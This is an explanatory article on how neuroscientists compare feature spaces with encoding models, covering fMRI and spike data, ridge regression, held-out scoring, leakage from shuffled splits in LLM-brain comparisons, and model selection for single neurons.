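# How neuroscientists compare feature spaces with encoding models, and what carries over to probing artificial networks

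## Feature spaces, encoding models and probes

An encoding model is a statistical model that predicts measured brain activity from a description of what a person or animal was seeing, hearing or doing. To work out what a part of the brain represents, neuroscientists describe the same stimuli in several ways, fit an encoding model to each description, and see which model best predicts the responses to new stimuli. In a closely related approach, researchers who study artificial neural networks train small models, called probes, that relate a network's internal activity to some property of its input. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, trace the idea of probing to neuroscience, where researchers were using it by the early 2000s. Several machine-learning groups took it up around 2016.

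### What the instruments record

Much of this work relies on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen disturbs the scanner's magnetic field and slightly weakens the signal. When neurons become more active they use more oxygen, but within about two seconds local blood flow rises by much more than the extra demand, so the share of oxygen-poor blood falls and the signal rises. Researchers call this the BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) signal. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, put the typical change at 0.6 to 0.8% of baseline. The change peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity and takes 12 to 20 seconds to fade.

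Because the response is so slow, the effects of stimuli that follow each other closely overlap. The Gallant Lab's *Overview of the Voxelwise Encoding Model (VEM) framework* describes one remedy, which is to include each stimulus feature in the model several times at different delays. Fitting the model then estimates the time course of the response at each place in the brain.

The scanner records one number for each voxel, a small cube of tissue, every second or two. A voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres holds about 16,000 to 24,000 neurons, according to *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades*. Many studies use larger voxels. One measuring 2.25 by 2.25 by 2.99 millimetres, a fairly common size, would hold nearly a quarter of a million neurons at the same density.

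That number is noisy. Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011), in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, define noise as activity without a reliable link to the stimulus or task. They list the scanner's thermal noise, breathing, and drifts in attention and arousal among its sources. Small head movements also add noise. Breathing adds noise both by moving the body and by changing the carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens blood vessels across the whole brain.

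Even a clean BOLD signal can also be hard to interpret. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured blood flow and oxygen use along with BOLD in 40 people who did mental arithmetic or recalled events from their own lives. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. Averaged over regions, oxygen use rose where the BOLD signal rose, but did not fall where the signal fell. An encoding model can still predict such voxels well, because it predicts the BOLD signal whatever its cause.

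Electrodes get much closer to the neurons. A thin probe in the tissue picks up spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which nearby neurons communicate. Sooriyaarachchi, Zhan and Baker (2025), in *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex*, recorded from the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats with 32-channel probes, at about 30,000 samples per second. Each channel picks up several cells at once, along with muscle activity, power-line hum and amplifier noise (*AECuration*). Software must then sort the spikes by grouping pulses with similar waveforms and assigning each group to one neuron.

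Spike sorting makes systematic errors. For *Systematic Spike Sorting Errors Revealed by Juxtacellular Ground Truth* (2026), Saccomano, Khaghani and colleagues recorded from awake mice with an ordinary probe and, at the same time, with an electrode right beside one neuron, which showed when that neuron really fired. Missed spikes clustered where the neuron fired a rapid burst that overlapped with other cells' spikes. Roughly half of the false detections probably came from overlapping spikes that the software separated incorrectly.

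Even a perfectly sorted neuron responds differently to repeats of the same stimulus. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues showed the same movies of natural images 20 times, and the spike trains varied between showings, much more in some neurons than in others. *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex* reports that in the primary visual cortex, the variance across repeats grows roughly in proportion to the mean response, so strong responses are also the most variable. Researchers can measure some causes of this variation. When Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues gave their model the electrical activity of the surrounding tissue as well as the images, the model predicted the spikes better, especially for the most variable neurons. "Noise" here means any variation that a given model leaves unexplained.

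### Describing a photograph

When a volunteer in the scanner looks at a photograph of a cow in a field with a barn behind it, a researcher who wants to predict the response must first turn the photograph into numbers. A feature space is a set of numerical variables that describes each stimulus, and many feature spaces can describe the same photograph. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, built three to study the brain areas that respond to scenes.

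The Fourier power space records how quickly brightness changes across the image and in which direction, regardless of what the picture shows. Grass and fence wire put energy into high spatial frequencies, and a plain sky puts it into low ones. Lescroart and colleagues divided this energy into eight bins, one for each combination of four orientations and two frequency bands split at five cycles per degree of visual angle, and added a ninth variable for the total. The distance space has five variables, one for each range of distance to the main object. Human raters saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and picked a range. If they judged the cow to be between 20 and 100 feet away, the photograph is coded as 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. For the category space, raters marked which of 19 kinds of thing were present, so the cow picture gets a 1 for "land mammal", "land", "sky" and "edifice" and a 0 for nearly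 everything else.

*Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes each of these spaces as a hypothesis about what the brain represents. The hypothesis can be tested because the space leaves some information out. A bus at the same distance as the cow has the same five distance values, so any model built on the distance space must predict the same response to both pictures. If a voxel reliably responds to buses and ignores cows, that model will fail to predict the difference.

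How a researcher codes a property as variables also affects a model's predictions. With distance in feet as a single variable, a linear model can only predict a response that rises or falls steadily as things get farther away. With five distance bins, it can fit a voxel that responds most at middle distances.

### The linear model

Let n be the number of stimuli and p the number of features. The features form a table X with n rows and p columns, and the responses of one voxel or neuron form a column y of n numbers. The linear encoding model is

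y = Xb + e

where b holds one weight per feature and e is the part of the response that the features do not account for, usually assumed to be Gaussian noise. Every voxel gets its own b. In the category space, with the 1,260 photographs that Lescroart and colleagues used for fitting, X has 1,260 rows and 19 columns, and the fit must find 19 weights per voxel.

Ordinary least squares picks the b that minimizes the squared error ‖y − Xb‖². The solution is b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. When two features nearly always occur together, as sky and land do in outdoor photographs, the inverse is unstable. It is then hard to tell from the data how much weight each feature should get, and a little noise can change the weights greatly. When one feature is an exact linear combination of others, the inverse doesn't exist and there is no unique solution. For example, every picture falls in exactly one of the five distance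 bins, so their columns always add up to 1, and one column is redundant if the model also contains a constant term. There is also no unique solution whenever there are more features than stimuli.

Ridge regression repairs this with a penalty on large weights. It minimises

‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

where λ is a positive number that the researcher sets. The solution becomes b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, with I the identity matrix, so that λ is added to every eigenvalue of XᵀX before the inversion. (An eigenvalue here measures how much the stimuli vary along one particular combination of features.) Take eigenvalues of 100 and 0.1. Their inverses are 0.01 and 10, so least squares amplifies noise along the weak combination enormously. With λ = 10 the inverses become about 0.009 and 0.1. The well-measured combination hardly changes, while the poorly measured one shrinks a hundredfold.

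A λ that is too small lets the model fit noise, and one that is too large shrinks real effects, so researchers try a range of values and keep the one that predicts best on data left out of the fit. Encoding models with thousands of features need this penalty, but Lescroart and colleagues could do without it because they had at most 19 features and more than a thousand images.

### Scoring the predictions

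A model with many weights can match the data it was fitted to and still be worthless, so the score has to come from responses to other stimuli. Two measures are standard. Pearson's correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and tells how closely the predicted and measured responses rise and fall together. The other is held-out R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here ŷᵢ is the predicted response to stimulus i, ȳ is the mean measured response, and both sums run over data not used for fitting. A perfect prediction scores 1, predicting the mean every time scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0, with no lower limit.

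Correlation ignores errors of scale and offset, while R² counts them. Suppose the responses average zero and a model predicts every one at exactly three times its true size. The correlation is 1, but each error is twice the response, so R² is 1 − 4 = −3. The squared correlation, r², equals the R² the model would reach if its predictions were rescaled and shifted to best fit the measured responses, so it can never be lower than R² on the same data. Lescroart and colleagues reported squared correlations, keeping the sign, so their figures are not directly comparable with R² values from other studies.

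People usually read R² as the share of variance that the model explains. Strictly, this holds for least squares on the data used for the fit, where predictions and errors are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total. With a ridge penalty or on new data, the variances no longer add up exactly, as Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out, though they and nearly everyone else still describe R² this way.

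### Why only the last step is linear

The brain's response to an image is a nonlinear function of its pixels, and encoding models put that nonlinearity into the features. Naselaris and colleagues illustrate this with a 2008 study from their own laboratory, in which people looked at greyscale photographs of natural scenes. The researchers first passed every photograph through a large bank of Gabor wavelets, small striped filters that each respond to one location, orientation and spatial frequency, much as cells in the early visual cortex do. This step was nonlinear, fixed in advance and identical for all voxels. They then fitted a linear map from the wavelet outputs to each voxel. When a human rater labels a photograph "land mammal", that is also a nonlinear step, and a far more drastic one.

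The final step is restricted to a linear map so that the prediction tests the features. A photograph's pixels contain the information that it shows a cow, so a flexible enough map from pixels could predict a voxel that responds only to animals. A researcher would then credit the pixel features for the prediction, even though the map had learned to detect animals. With a linear map, the features must already represent the relevant distinctions more or less explicitly. Linear maps are also quick to fit, which helps when one brain has a hundred thousand voxels.

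Still, the linear map is a convention. Ivanova and colleagues note that much of the computation in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, is nonlinear, and so are most of the steps from layer to layer in an artificial language network. A linear map therefore only approximates what the next stage of processing can use. The method is still in use. *Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex*, from 2026, describes the same two stages, usually with ordinary least squares or ridge regression for the linear one.

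### Encoding, decoding and probes

A decoding model works in the opposite direction, predicting a variable of interest from responses. In an early example from 2003, David Cox and Robert Savoy showed people pictures of birds, chairs, garden gnomes, teapots and other objects, and trained classifiers to name the category from the pattern of activity across many voxels. If a decoder succeeds on new data, the region contains information about the variable. Decoding is useful for detecting this information partly because a decoder can be compared directly with what the person does. As Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) explain in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, a decoder also combines evidence across voxels and can cancel noise that they share, which a separate encoding model for each voxel cannot do.

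Encoding models are better suited than decoders to comparing feature spaces. Every encoding model of a voxel predicts that voxel's activity, so scores for Fourier power and object categories are in the same units. Decoders' scores have no common scale. For example, one decoder might name the object category correctly 80% of the time while another estimates distance with a correlation of 0.6, and there is no way to convert between the two scores. Naselaris and colleagues add that an encoding model that predicts all the variance that is not noise leaves nothing more to explain, but perfect decoding of one variable doesn't establish how many others could be decoded from the same region.

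Common units do not make the comparison fair, though. Ivanova and colleagues describe a feature space that lists every letter of every word in a sentence. It will almost certainly predict responses better than a short list of grammatical labels, but a researcher would learn next to nothing from it.

Probes of artificial networks belong to the same family. Every unit in a network produces a number for each input, called its activation, and these activations take the place of the voxels. Ivanova and colleagues define a probe as a supervised model that finds the best mapping between activations and a set of target features, and observe that the vast majority of probes have been decoders. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) warn that the terms "encoder" and "decoder" can cause confusion, because in machine learning they traditionally refer to parts of a network.

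Decoding probes also have a problem of units, because their accuracies for different features are not on a common scale. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed wav2vec2, a network trained on recorded speech, and recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. They draw no firm conclusion from these accuracies about which feature matters more to the network. An encoding probe, which predicts the activations from the features, measures both features on the same scale.

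Whether a probe predicts features from activations or activations from features, the researcher has to choose the target features, which by definition come from outside the network. The researcher also has to choose how to represent each fact, because the same fact can be written as different target variables. For example, a piece on a game board can be labeled black or white, or mine or yours.

Neuroscientists and researchers who probe networks can both describe the same inputs in many ways, but they have only one set of responses on which to test those descriptions. If they try enough descriptions, one will fit well by chance, and they won't be able to tell this from its score.

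## Testing feature spaces on data they were not fitted to

An encoding model can fit its training data perfectly with almost any feature space that is large enough. Suppose a researcher describes each of 384 sentences with 1,600 numbers and fits one voxel's responses by least squares. Unless the descriptions are linearly dependent, the fitted weights will reproduce all 384 responses exactly, and they would do so even if the responses had been shuffled before fitting. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore not evidence for the feature space.

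### Fitting, tuning and test data

For ridge regression, the researcher splits the data into fitting, tuning and test sets, because the penalty λ must be chosen as well as the weights. In the usual routine, which Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe, the researcher compares candidate penalties on the tuning data, uses the best one to refit the model on the fitting and tuning data combined, and scores the model on the test data. Many papers call the tuning data the "validation set", though some groups use that name for the test data.

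Scanner time is expensive, and a single three-way split leaves little data for each purpose. Nested cross-validation rotates the roles, so that every response eventually serves for fitting, tuning and testing, but never for two of them at once. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, applied it to fMRI recordings of people listening to eight stories:

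1. Set one story aside as test data.
2. Set one of the other seven aside as tuning data, fit the model on the remaining six with every candidate penalty, and score each fit on the tuning story.
3. Repeat step 2 until each of the seven has served as the tuning story, and keep the penalty with the best overall score.
4. Refit on all seven stories with that penalty and predict the responses to the test story.
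5. Start again with another test story, until there are predictions for all eight.

With 20 candidate penalties, this takes 8 × 7 × 20 = 1,120 fits plus eight refits for each response and feature space. The eight final models have different weights and may have different penalties, so the score describes the whole procedure rather than any one fitted model.

Feghhi and colleagues pooled the predictions from all the test folds and calculated a single score, a variant of held-out R² called out-of-sample R²:

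R²(out of sample) = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ_fit)²

Here ȳ_fit is the mean response in the fitting data. The ordinary formula uses the mean of the test data, which is not available when the model is fitted. Suppose the responses to the test story average half a standard deviation higher than the responses to the other seven. A model with no features, which always predicts the fitting mean, scores −0.25 on the ordinary formula and 0 on this one. With this formula, any score above zero means that the features helped.

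The test data must be kept out of every step of fitting, including preprocessing. If a researcher standardises the features with the mean and standard deviation of the whole recording, the test data have influenced the fit. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) applies the same rule to decisions about when to stop training and where to set thresholds. In *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), the researchers chose the time delays, the penalty and the number of principal components using only the fitting data.

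### Choosing the winner by its test score

Nested cross-validation protects only the choices that the researcher makes in the inner loop. It's easy to tune the penalties there but then compare many feature spaces on their outer test scores and report the best one, which leaves the choice of feature space unprotected.

If 48 feature spaces are all unrelated to a voxel's responses, the correlations between predicted and measured responses on 400 independent test stimuli will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the 48 sets of predictions are independent of one another, the highest correlation will average about 0.11, and someone who sees only that result will take it for a small real effect. The highest score is also biased upward when the feature spaces do predict something, because the winner usually predicts well and also benefits from noise. The bias grows with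 the number of candidates and with the noise in the test scores, and it shrinks when the candidates resemble each other.

Once researchers use test scores to choose a feature space, the test data become tuning data. An unbiased score for the winner requires further data that played no part in the choice. The winner will usually score lower on the new data, because its earlier score was partly luck. The choice itself may still be wrong, especially if the runner-up was close, and checking this requires scoring both on the new data. If the researchers then change the features and try again, the new data become tuning data too. Alternatively, they can choose the feature space in the inner loop of nested cross-validation, so that the outer folds score the whole procedure of trying 48 feature spaces and keeping the best.

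Comparisons between brains and language models involve this kind of choice, because the activations of each layer of a language model form a separate feature space. In an influential 2021 study, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues scored the layers of 43 models and reported each model's best layer. For comparability, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) also picked layers by test score in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They gave the simple rival models 48 settings, to match the 48 layers of the language model GPT2-XL. When they chose on the tuning data instead, the results were nearly identical. They had picked one layer for all the voxels, which leaves much less room for luck than a separate choice for every voxel.

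### What a split has to keep together

Testing on held-out data assumes that the test data are separate from the fitting data. In a continuous recording they may not be, because the BOLD response and many sources of noise change slowly, so two scans taken two seconds apart are nearly identical. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. If a researcher assigns the scans of a story to eight folds at random, about 98% of the test scans will have at least one immediate neighbour in the fitting data.

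Feghhi and colleagues built a feature space with no information about what any sentence means, the Orthogonal Autocorrelated Sequences Model (OASM), to show how much a model can gain from this. They started with one column per sentence, containing a 1 for that sentence and 0 for all others, then blurred each column over the neighbouring sentences of the same passage. As a result, sentences in the same passage have similar values, while sentences in different passages have no nonzero columns in common.

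Suppose a volunteer was drowsy during one passage, and a voxel responded weakly to its first, third and fourth sentences. If those three sentences are in the fitting data, OASM's regression gives the passage's columns negative weights and correctly predicts a weak response to the second sentence. But if the whole passage is in the test set, its columns contain only zeros in the fitting data and get no weight, so OASM can only predict the mean and always scores zero.

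The remedy is to hold out contiguous blocks of time. Blocks still touch at their edges, so many researchers also drop some data on either side of each boundary. *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) compared three kinds of split on two fMRI data sets of people listening to stories. Shuffled splits gave substantially higher scores than contiguous ones, and trimming the boundaries lowered the scores further. How much to trim depends on the recording. *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie* (2026) recommends a gap of 32 seconds between fitting, tuning and test data, because shorter gaps inflated scores even for single neurons.

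Leaving out whole stories avoids most of the boundaries between training and test data. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, left out six or seven of their 27 stories at a time. This takes a lot of data, and each fold's result depends on which stories are in it. Even with contiguous splits, two slow signals can drift together by chance through a whole session, which is a particular concern with single neurons.

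A language model's context can also leak information from the fitting data into the test data, because the model's activations for a sentence depend on the sentences before it. A researcher can prevent this by clearing the context at the boundary of each fold.

Shuffling does not always do this much damage. In *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for recordings that track blood oxygen with near-infrared light, switching from shuffled to blocked splits lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on average and barely changed the ranking of ten models. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a survey of 2,047 data sets from many fields, concludes that random splits are adequate where the data have no order in time. An experiment that shows separate photographs in random order comes closer to meeting that condition, provided that all repeats of a photograph stay on the same side of the split.

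### How much did simple features explain?

Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the three data sets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. The main one is an fMRI study of people reading short passages one sentence at a time. Nine participants read 384 sentences in its first experiment, and six read 243 in its second. In the second data set, five patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain read 52 eight-word sentences. In the third, five people heard the set of eight stories in the scanner. Schrimpf and colleagues had used shuffled splits and found that GPT2-XL predicted brain responses best, accounting in one data set for all the variance that the noise left explainable.

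With shuffled splits, OASM beat GPT2-XL in both passage experiments. To see whether the two were predicting the same thing, Feghhi and colleagues fitted a joint model with both feature spaces and calculated

Ω = 1 − (R² of both − R² of the simple model) / R² of GPT2-XL

which is the share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that the simple model also accounts for. It came to 81.5% in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second. The layers changed places too. The early and late layers of GPT2-XL predicted best under shuffled splits, and the middle layers predicted best under contiguous ones. The correlation between the two patterns was −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second, so a researcher using shuffled splits would have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about which layers resemble the brain.

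They used contiguous splits for the rest of the analysis, keeping sentences from the same passage together. They then tested simple features that could be mistaken for language processing, including the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage. These two features take only five numbers per sentence, yet together they accounted for 98.4% and 100% of the variance explained by an untrained GPT2-XL, a network with random weights. Even a random GPT2-XL contains position, because it adds a fixed vector to each word according to its place in the text. It also contains length, because its first layer shifts each word's activations upward on average, and these shifts add up over the sentence. This offers another explanation for the good scores of untrained networks, which had led some researchers to suggest that the network's design is itself brain-like.

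For the trained network, features were added one step at a time. A static word vector is a list of numbers that stays the same for a word wherever it appears.

| Features in the simple model | Share of trained GPT2-XL's variance, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus vectors for word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
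| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The structure features came from GPT2-XL's own activations, averaged over 100 sentences with the same grammar and different words, so the last row isn't independent of the network. The percentages were calculated for each participant and then averaged. Averaging the scores first and then dividing gives somewhat lower figures for the second row, about 76% and 87%. For each voxel, Feghhi and colleagues also chose the combination of features that scored best on the test data, which is again selection by test score. This raises both terms of the subtraction in Ω, so some of the bias cancels, but not necessarily all. The main result doesn't depend on this step. Without it, length, position and static word vectors together scored 72% as high as GPT2-XL in the first experiment and higher than GPT2-XL in the second.

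The absolute scores were also low. Without noise correction, GPT2-XL alone reached an R² of 0.032 in the first experiment and 0.037 in the second.

Shuffling affected the electrode recordings less, perhaps because electrical signals are less autocorrelated than fMRI, but OASM still accounted for 56.8% of the variance GPT2-XL explained under shuffled splits. Under contiguous splits, a feature space containing only each word's position in its sentence accounted for 81.6% of the variance GPT2-XL explained. On the stories, OASM's R² under shuffled splits was about 104 times GPT2-XL's. With whole stories held out, GPT2-XL predicted none of the 60 brain regions significantly better than the mean.

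### The larger reanalysis and its critics

Hadidi and colleagues extended the work to 45 models and three ways of combining a network's activations over the words of a sentence. The 2021 study had reported that models trained to predict the next word matched the brain best, and that better next-word prediction went with better brain prediction. Under contiguous splits, neither result held on these data sets. Models that use context outperformed static word vectors, but among the models that use context, next-word prediction no longer correlated significantly with brain scores. Model rankings on one data set also mostly stopped predicting rankings on another.

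Part of the earlier advantage came from representing a sentence by the network's activations at its last word, a common choice that was unrelated to the split. On the passage data, this put models that read in both directions at a disadvantage. Models that read only left to right were significantly better in 51.1% of comparisons with last-word activations, but in fewer than 10% with activations averaged or summed over the whole sentence.

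One reply to the criticism of shuffled splits is that contiguous splits are harder, because the model has to predict responses to unfamiliar subject matter. In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used shuffled splits of the passage data, then tried splitting by passage. The score fell from about 0.35 to about 0.10. They listed three possible causes: autocorrelation, leakage through the language model's context, and the difficulty of new topics. Removing the context lowered the shuffled score only to about 0.26, so they tentatively ruled out context as the main cause. They thought separating the other two might require new recordings.

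The folds in the two reanalyses partly separate the two explanations. The passages cover 24 topics, with three or four passages each, and every test passage had others on the same topic in the fitting data. Scores still fell, so new topics are unlikely to explain most of the drop. Autocorrelation is the better explanation, though Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that OASM probably also captures some real effects of language. Sentences from the same passage resemble each other in meaning, and these data can't separate the effect of that resemblance from slow drift.

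Samuel Nastase, who studies how the brain processes spoken stories, accepted the point about shuffling in a public review of the 2025 preprint, but objected mainly to how far people might take it (Nastase, 2025, *Open reviews*). Most of the studies he checked had used contiguous splits or separate test stories, and larger studies, with 100 participants in fMRI and 95 in magnetic recordings, had found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores. He also thought the three data sets were unusual, with small samples and artificial texts, and that the analysis covered only a narrow set of voxels. The published paper addresses much of this by limiting its conclusions to the three data sets and reporting that only one of 28 studies on other data had shuffled.

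Nastase also found two faults in the preprint's methods. The preprint standardised the features over the whole data set before splitting it, and set negative R² values to zero in each voxel before averaging. This clipping inflates weak results. If half the voxels score −0.04 and half score +0.04 by chance, clipping raises the average from zero to 0.02. The published version standardises within the fitting data and clips only each participant's average.

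In a separate reanalysis, *How well do language models describe the brain?*, Fodor (2025) used six fMRI data sets with 74 participants and cut the stories into separate sentences to reduce autocorrelation. Every model still correlated with the brain data. Language models usually did better than static word vectors, but the advantage was modest and varied between data sets. The shuffled splits had therefore exaggerated the differences between models, but the models can still predict some of the brain data.

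### New noise, new stimuli, new kinds of stimuli

The meaning of a good score depends on how the researcher splits the data. Suppose volunteers see every photograph several times, and the researcher fits on some of the repeats and tests on the others. Only the noise in the test data is new. A feature space with one column per photograph would score very well, because its fitted weights can store the average response to each photograph, even though it describes nothing about what the photographs show. A good score on this test shows that the responses are repeatable, but it can't support a hypothesis about what a voxel represents.

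In *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) treat testing on new stimuli as a standard requirement. They fit and test a separate model for each participant, so each person provides a replication of the result. Repeating stimuli within the test set is still useful, because averaging the responses reduces noise. In one data set that Binhuraib and colleagues used, participants heard the same ten-minute test story in five sessions. With shuffled splits of a story, a model can do well by interpolating between moments it was fitted to, even though the test sentences never appear in the fitting data.

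Predicting responses to new kinds of stimuli is a harder test. The passage experiments tested models on new passages about familiar topics, but a researcher could instead leave a whole topic out of the fitting data. Nastase mentions studies that allowed no word to appear in both the fitting and test data, and others that tested a model on different people from those it was fitted to.

Failure on a new kind of stimulus is harder to interpret than failure on a new example of a familiar kind. If a researcher leaves every photograph of a land mammal out of the fitting data, the "land mammal" column in the category space contains only zeros, so it gets no weight. The model will then miss a voxel's response to cows even if the voxel does respond to land mammals. The Fourier power space has no such gap, because pictures of cows and buildings both have values on all its variables. It may predict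 responses to cows better for that reason alone.

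## Choosing among variables for single neurons

Researchers who record single neurons usually start with a few candidate variables, such as an animal's location and running speed, and want to know which of them a given neuron responds to. They compare models on held-out data, as with voxels, but the response is now a spike count, which is zero most of the time.

### Predicting spike counts

Suppose a neuron fires once per second on average and the researcher counts its spikes in bins of 20 milliseconds. About 98% of the bins will be empty. A linear model can predict negative counts here, and least squares gives every bin equal weight even though the counts vary more when the rate is high. The linear-nonlinear-Poisson model avoids both problems. It adds up weighted features, as a linear encoding model does, and then takes the exponential:

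λₜ = exp(Σᵢ xᵢₜ · wᵢ)

Here λₜ is the expected number of spikes in time bin t, xᵢₜ describes variable i at that moment, and wᵢ holds its weights. The exponential keeps the prediction positive. It also makes the effects multiply, so if one location triples a cell's rate and one direction doubles it, the cell fires six times as fast when both apply. The count n then varies around λ according to the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean:

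P(n | λ) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

The fit looks for the weights that make the recorded spikes most probable. To score the model, the researcher asks how much more probable the held-out spikes are under the model than under a constant firing rate λ̄:

gain = (1/N) Σₜ log₂ [P(nₜ | λₜ) / P(nₜ | λ̄)]

N is the number of held-out spikes, so the gain is in bits per spike. As with held-out R², a constant prediction scores 0 and a worse one scores below 0, but a perfect score is not 1. Suppose a mouse spends half its time in each half of a box. If a cell fires only in the left half and the model predicts this correctly, the gain is 1 bit per spike. If the cell instead fires three times as fast on the left as on the right, a correct model's gain is only about 0.19 bits per spike. Overconfident predictions can lower the score sharply, because a single spike in a bin where the model predicted a thousandth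 of the average rate subtracts about 10 bits from the total.

### Fifteen models for each cell

In *A Multiplexed, Heterogeneous, and Adaptive Code for Navigation in Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, Hardcastle, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) fitted this model to 794 neurons from 14 mice foraging for scattered cereal in an open box. The medial entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, contains grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, and other cells that respond to walls, head direction or running speed. Earlier studies had classified these cells by how closely their responses matched an expected shape, such as the hexagonal pattern of a grid cell, but many cells matched none of the shapes.

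The candidate variables were position, head direction, running speed and the phase of the theta rhythm, a 4 to 12 Hz oscillation in the brain's electrical activity. Hardcastle and colleagues divided each variable into bins, as Lescroart and colleagues had done with distance, so they did not have to assume a particular shape for the response. The full model has 446 weights, and a cell that fires once per second produces only about 1,800 spikes in half an hour. To limit overfitting, Hardcastle and colleagues penalised differences between the weights of neighbouring bins.

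Four variables give fifteen models: four with one variable, six with two, four with three and one with all four. The researchers fitted all fifteen to each cell, scored them by ten-fold cross-validation and chose one by forward search. If position scored best among the single variables, for example, they took the best of the three pairs that included position and tested whether it beat position alone, using a one-sided signed-rank test on the ten folds with a threshold of p < 0.05. If it did, they went on to the triples that contained that pair; otherwise they kept the simpler model. They left the cell unclassified if the chosen model did not also beat a constant firing rate.

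| Variable | Bins | Cells assigned | Share of all 794 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta phase | 18 | 464 | 58% |
| Position | 400 | 421 | 53% |
| Head direction | 18 | 254 | 32% |
| Running speed | 10 | 242 | 30% |

The forward search selected at least one variable for 617 cells (77%), and for 56 of these it selected only theta phase. The older method, which scores the shapes of tuning curves, classified 42% of the same cells. The forward search identified 37% of cells as responding to more than one of position, direction and speed, compared with 7% for the shape scores. However, it selected no variable for 49 cells that the shape scores had classified. The responses of these cells were less stable over the session, which makes held-out prediction harder.

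### What a forward search can miss

A forward search keeps the winner of each round, so if position wins the first, the search never tests a pair without position. If a cell responds to two variables and a third is a blend of both, the blend may win the first round and stay in the model even after the other two have made it redundant. The search can also stop too early. When two variables rise and fall together but have opposite effects on the firing rate, each may predict almost nothing alone, although the two together predict well. With only four variables, a researcher can compare all fifteen models, but comparing more models makes it more likely that one wins by chance.

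The search can also choose only among the fifteen fitted models. These models multiply the effects of their variables, so none can describe a cell that fires most when the animal faces north in one corner of the box and south in another. They leave out any variable not on the list. *Subicular neurons encode concave and convex geometries* used the same fifteen-model design in a neighbouring region but replaced theta phase with the direction of a corner relative to the animal. *Integrating Statistical and Machine Learning Approaches for Neural Classification* notes that the firing of hippocampal neurons also depends on the timing of past spikes.

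If the candidate variables omit the one a neuron encodes, a related variable may appear to explain its activity. Peyrache, Schieferstein and Buzsáki (2017), in *Transformation of the head-direction signal into a spatial code*, found that head-direction cells can appear to carry information about location because walls limit how an animal can move. An analysis that omits head direction may therefore attribute these cells' activity to position.

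A cell may still respond to a variable that fails the significance test. Hardcastle and colleagues repeated the search for position and head direction separately for fast and slow running, after matching the two sets of data for location, direction and number of spikes. Among 234 cells with consistent results, 223 encoded at least one of the two variables at high speed, but only 177 did at low speed. The test is also approximate. Any two of the ten fits share eight-ninths of their fitting data, so the ten differences are not independent.

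### Action values in neurons that could not encode them

A dispute about the striatum, a deep structure involved in choosing actions, shows how badly the assignment of variables can go wrong. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, each with its own probability of reward, and the probabilities change from one block of trials to the next. Many researchers model the animal's learning with an action value Q for each option, updated after each choice of that option:

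Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

After each choice, the chosen action's value Q changes by α(R − Q), where R is 1 for a reward and 0 otherwise, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, a reward raises a value of 0.5 to 0.55. Researchers estimate the values of the two actions, Q₁ and Q₂, from the animal's choices and regress each neuron's spike counts on them. If exactly one of the two has a significant weight, they call the cell an action-value neuron. Studies using this method have found such neurons in 12 to 40% of striatal recordings.

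Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated 20,000 neurons that followed one of the two values, and the standard analysis identified 42% of them as action-value neurons. They then simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, by about 0.1 spikes per second from one trial to the next, and paired them with unrelated sessions. The analysis labelled 42% of these as action-value neurons too. With two tests at the 5% level, chance would give slightly under 10%.

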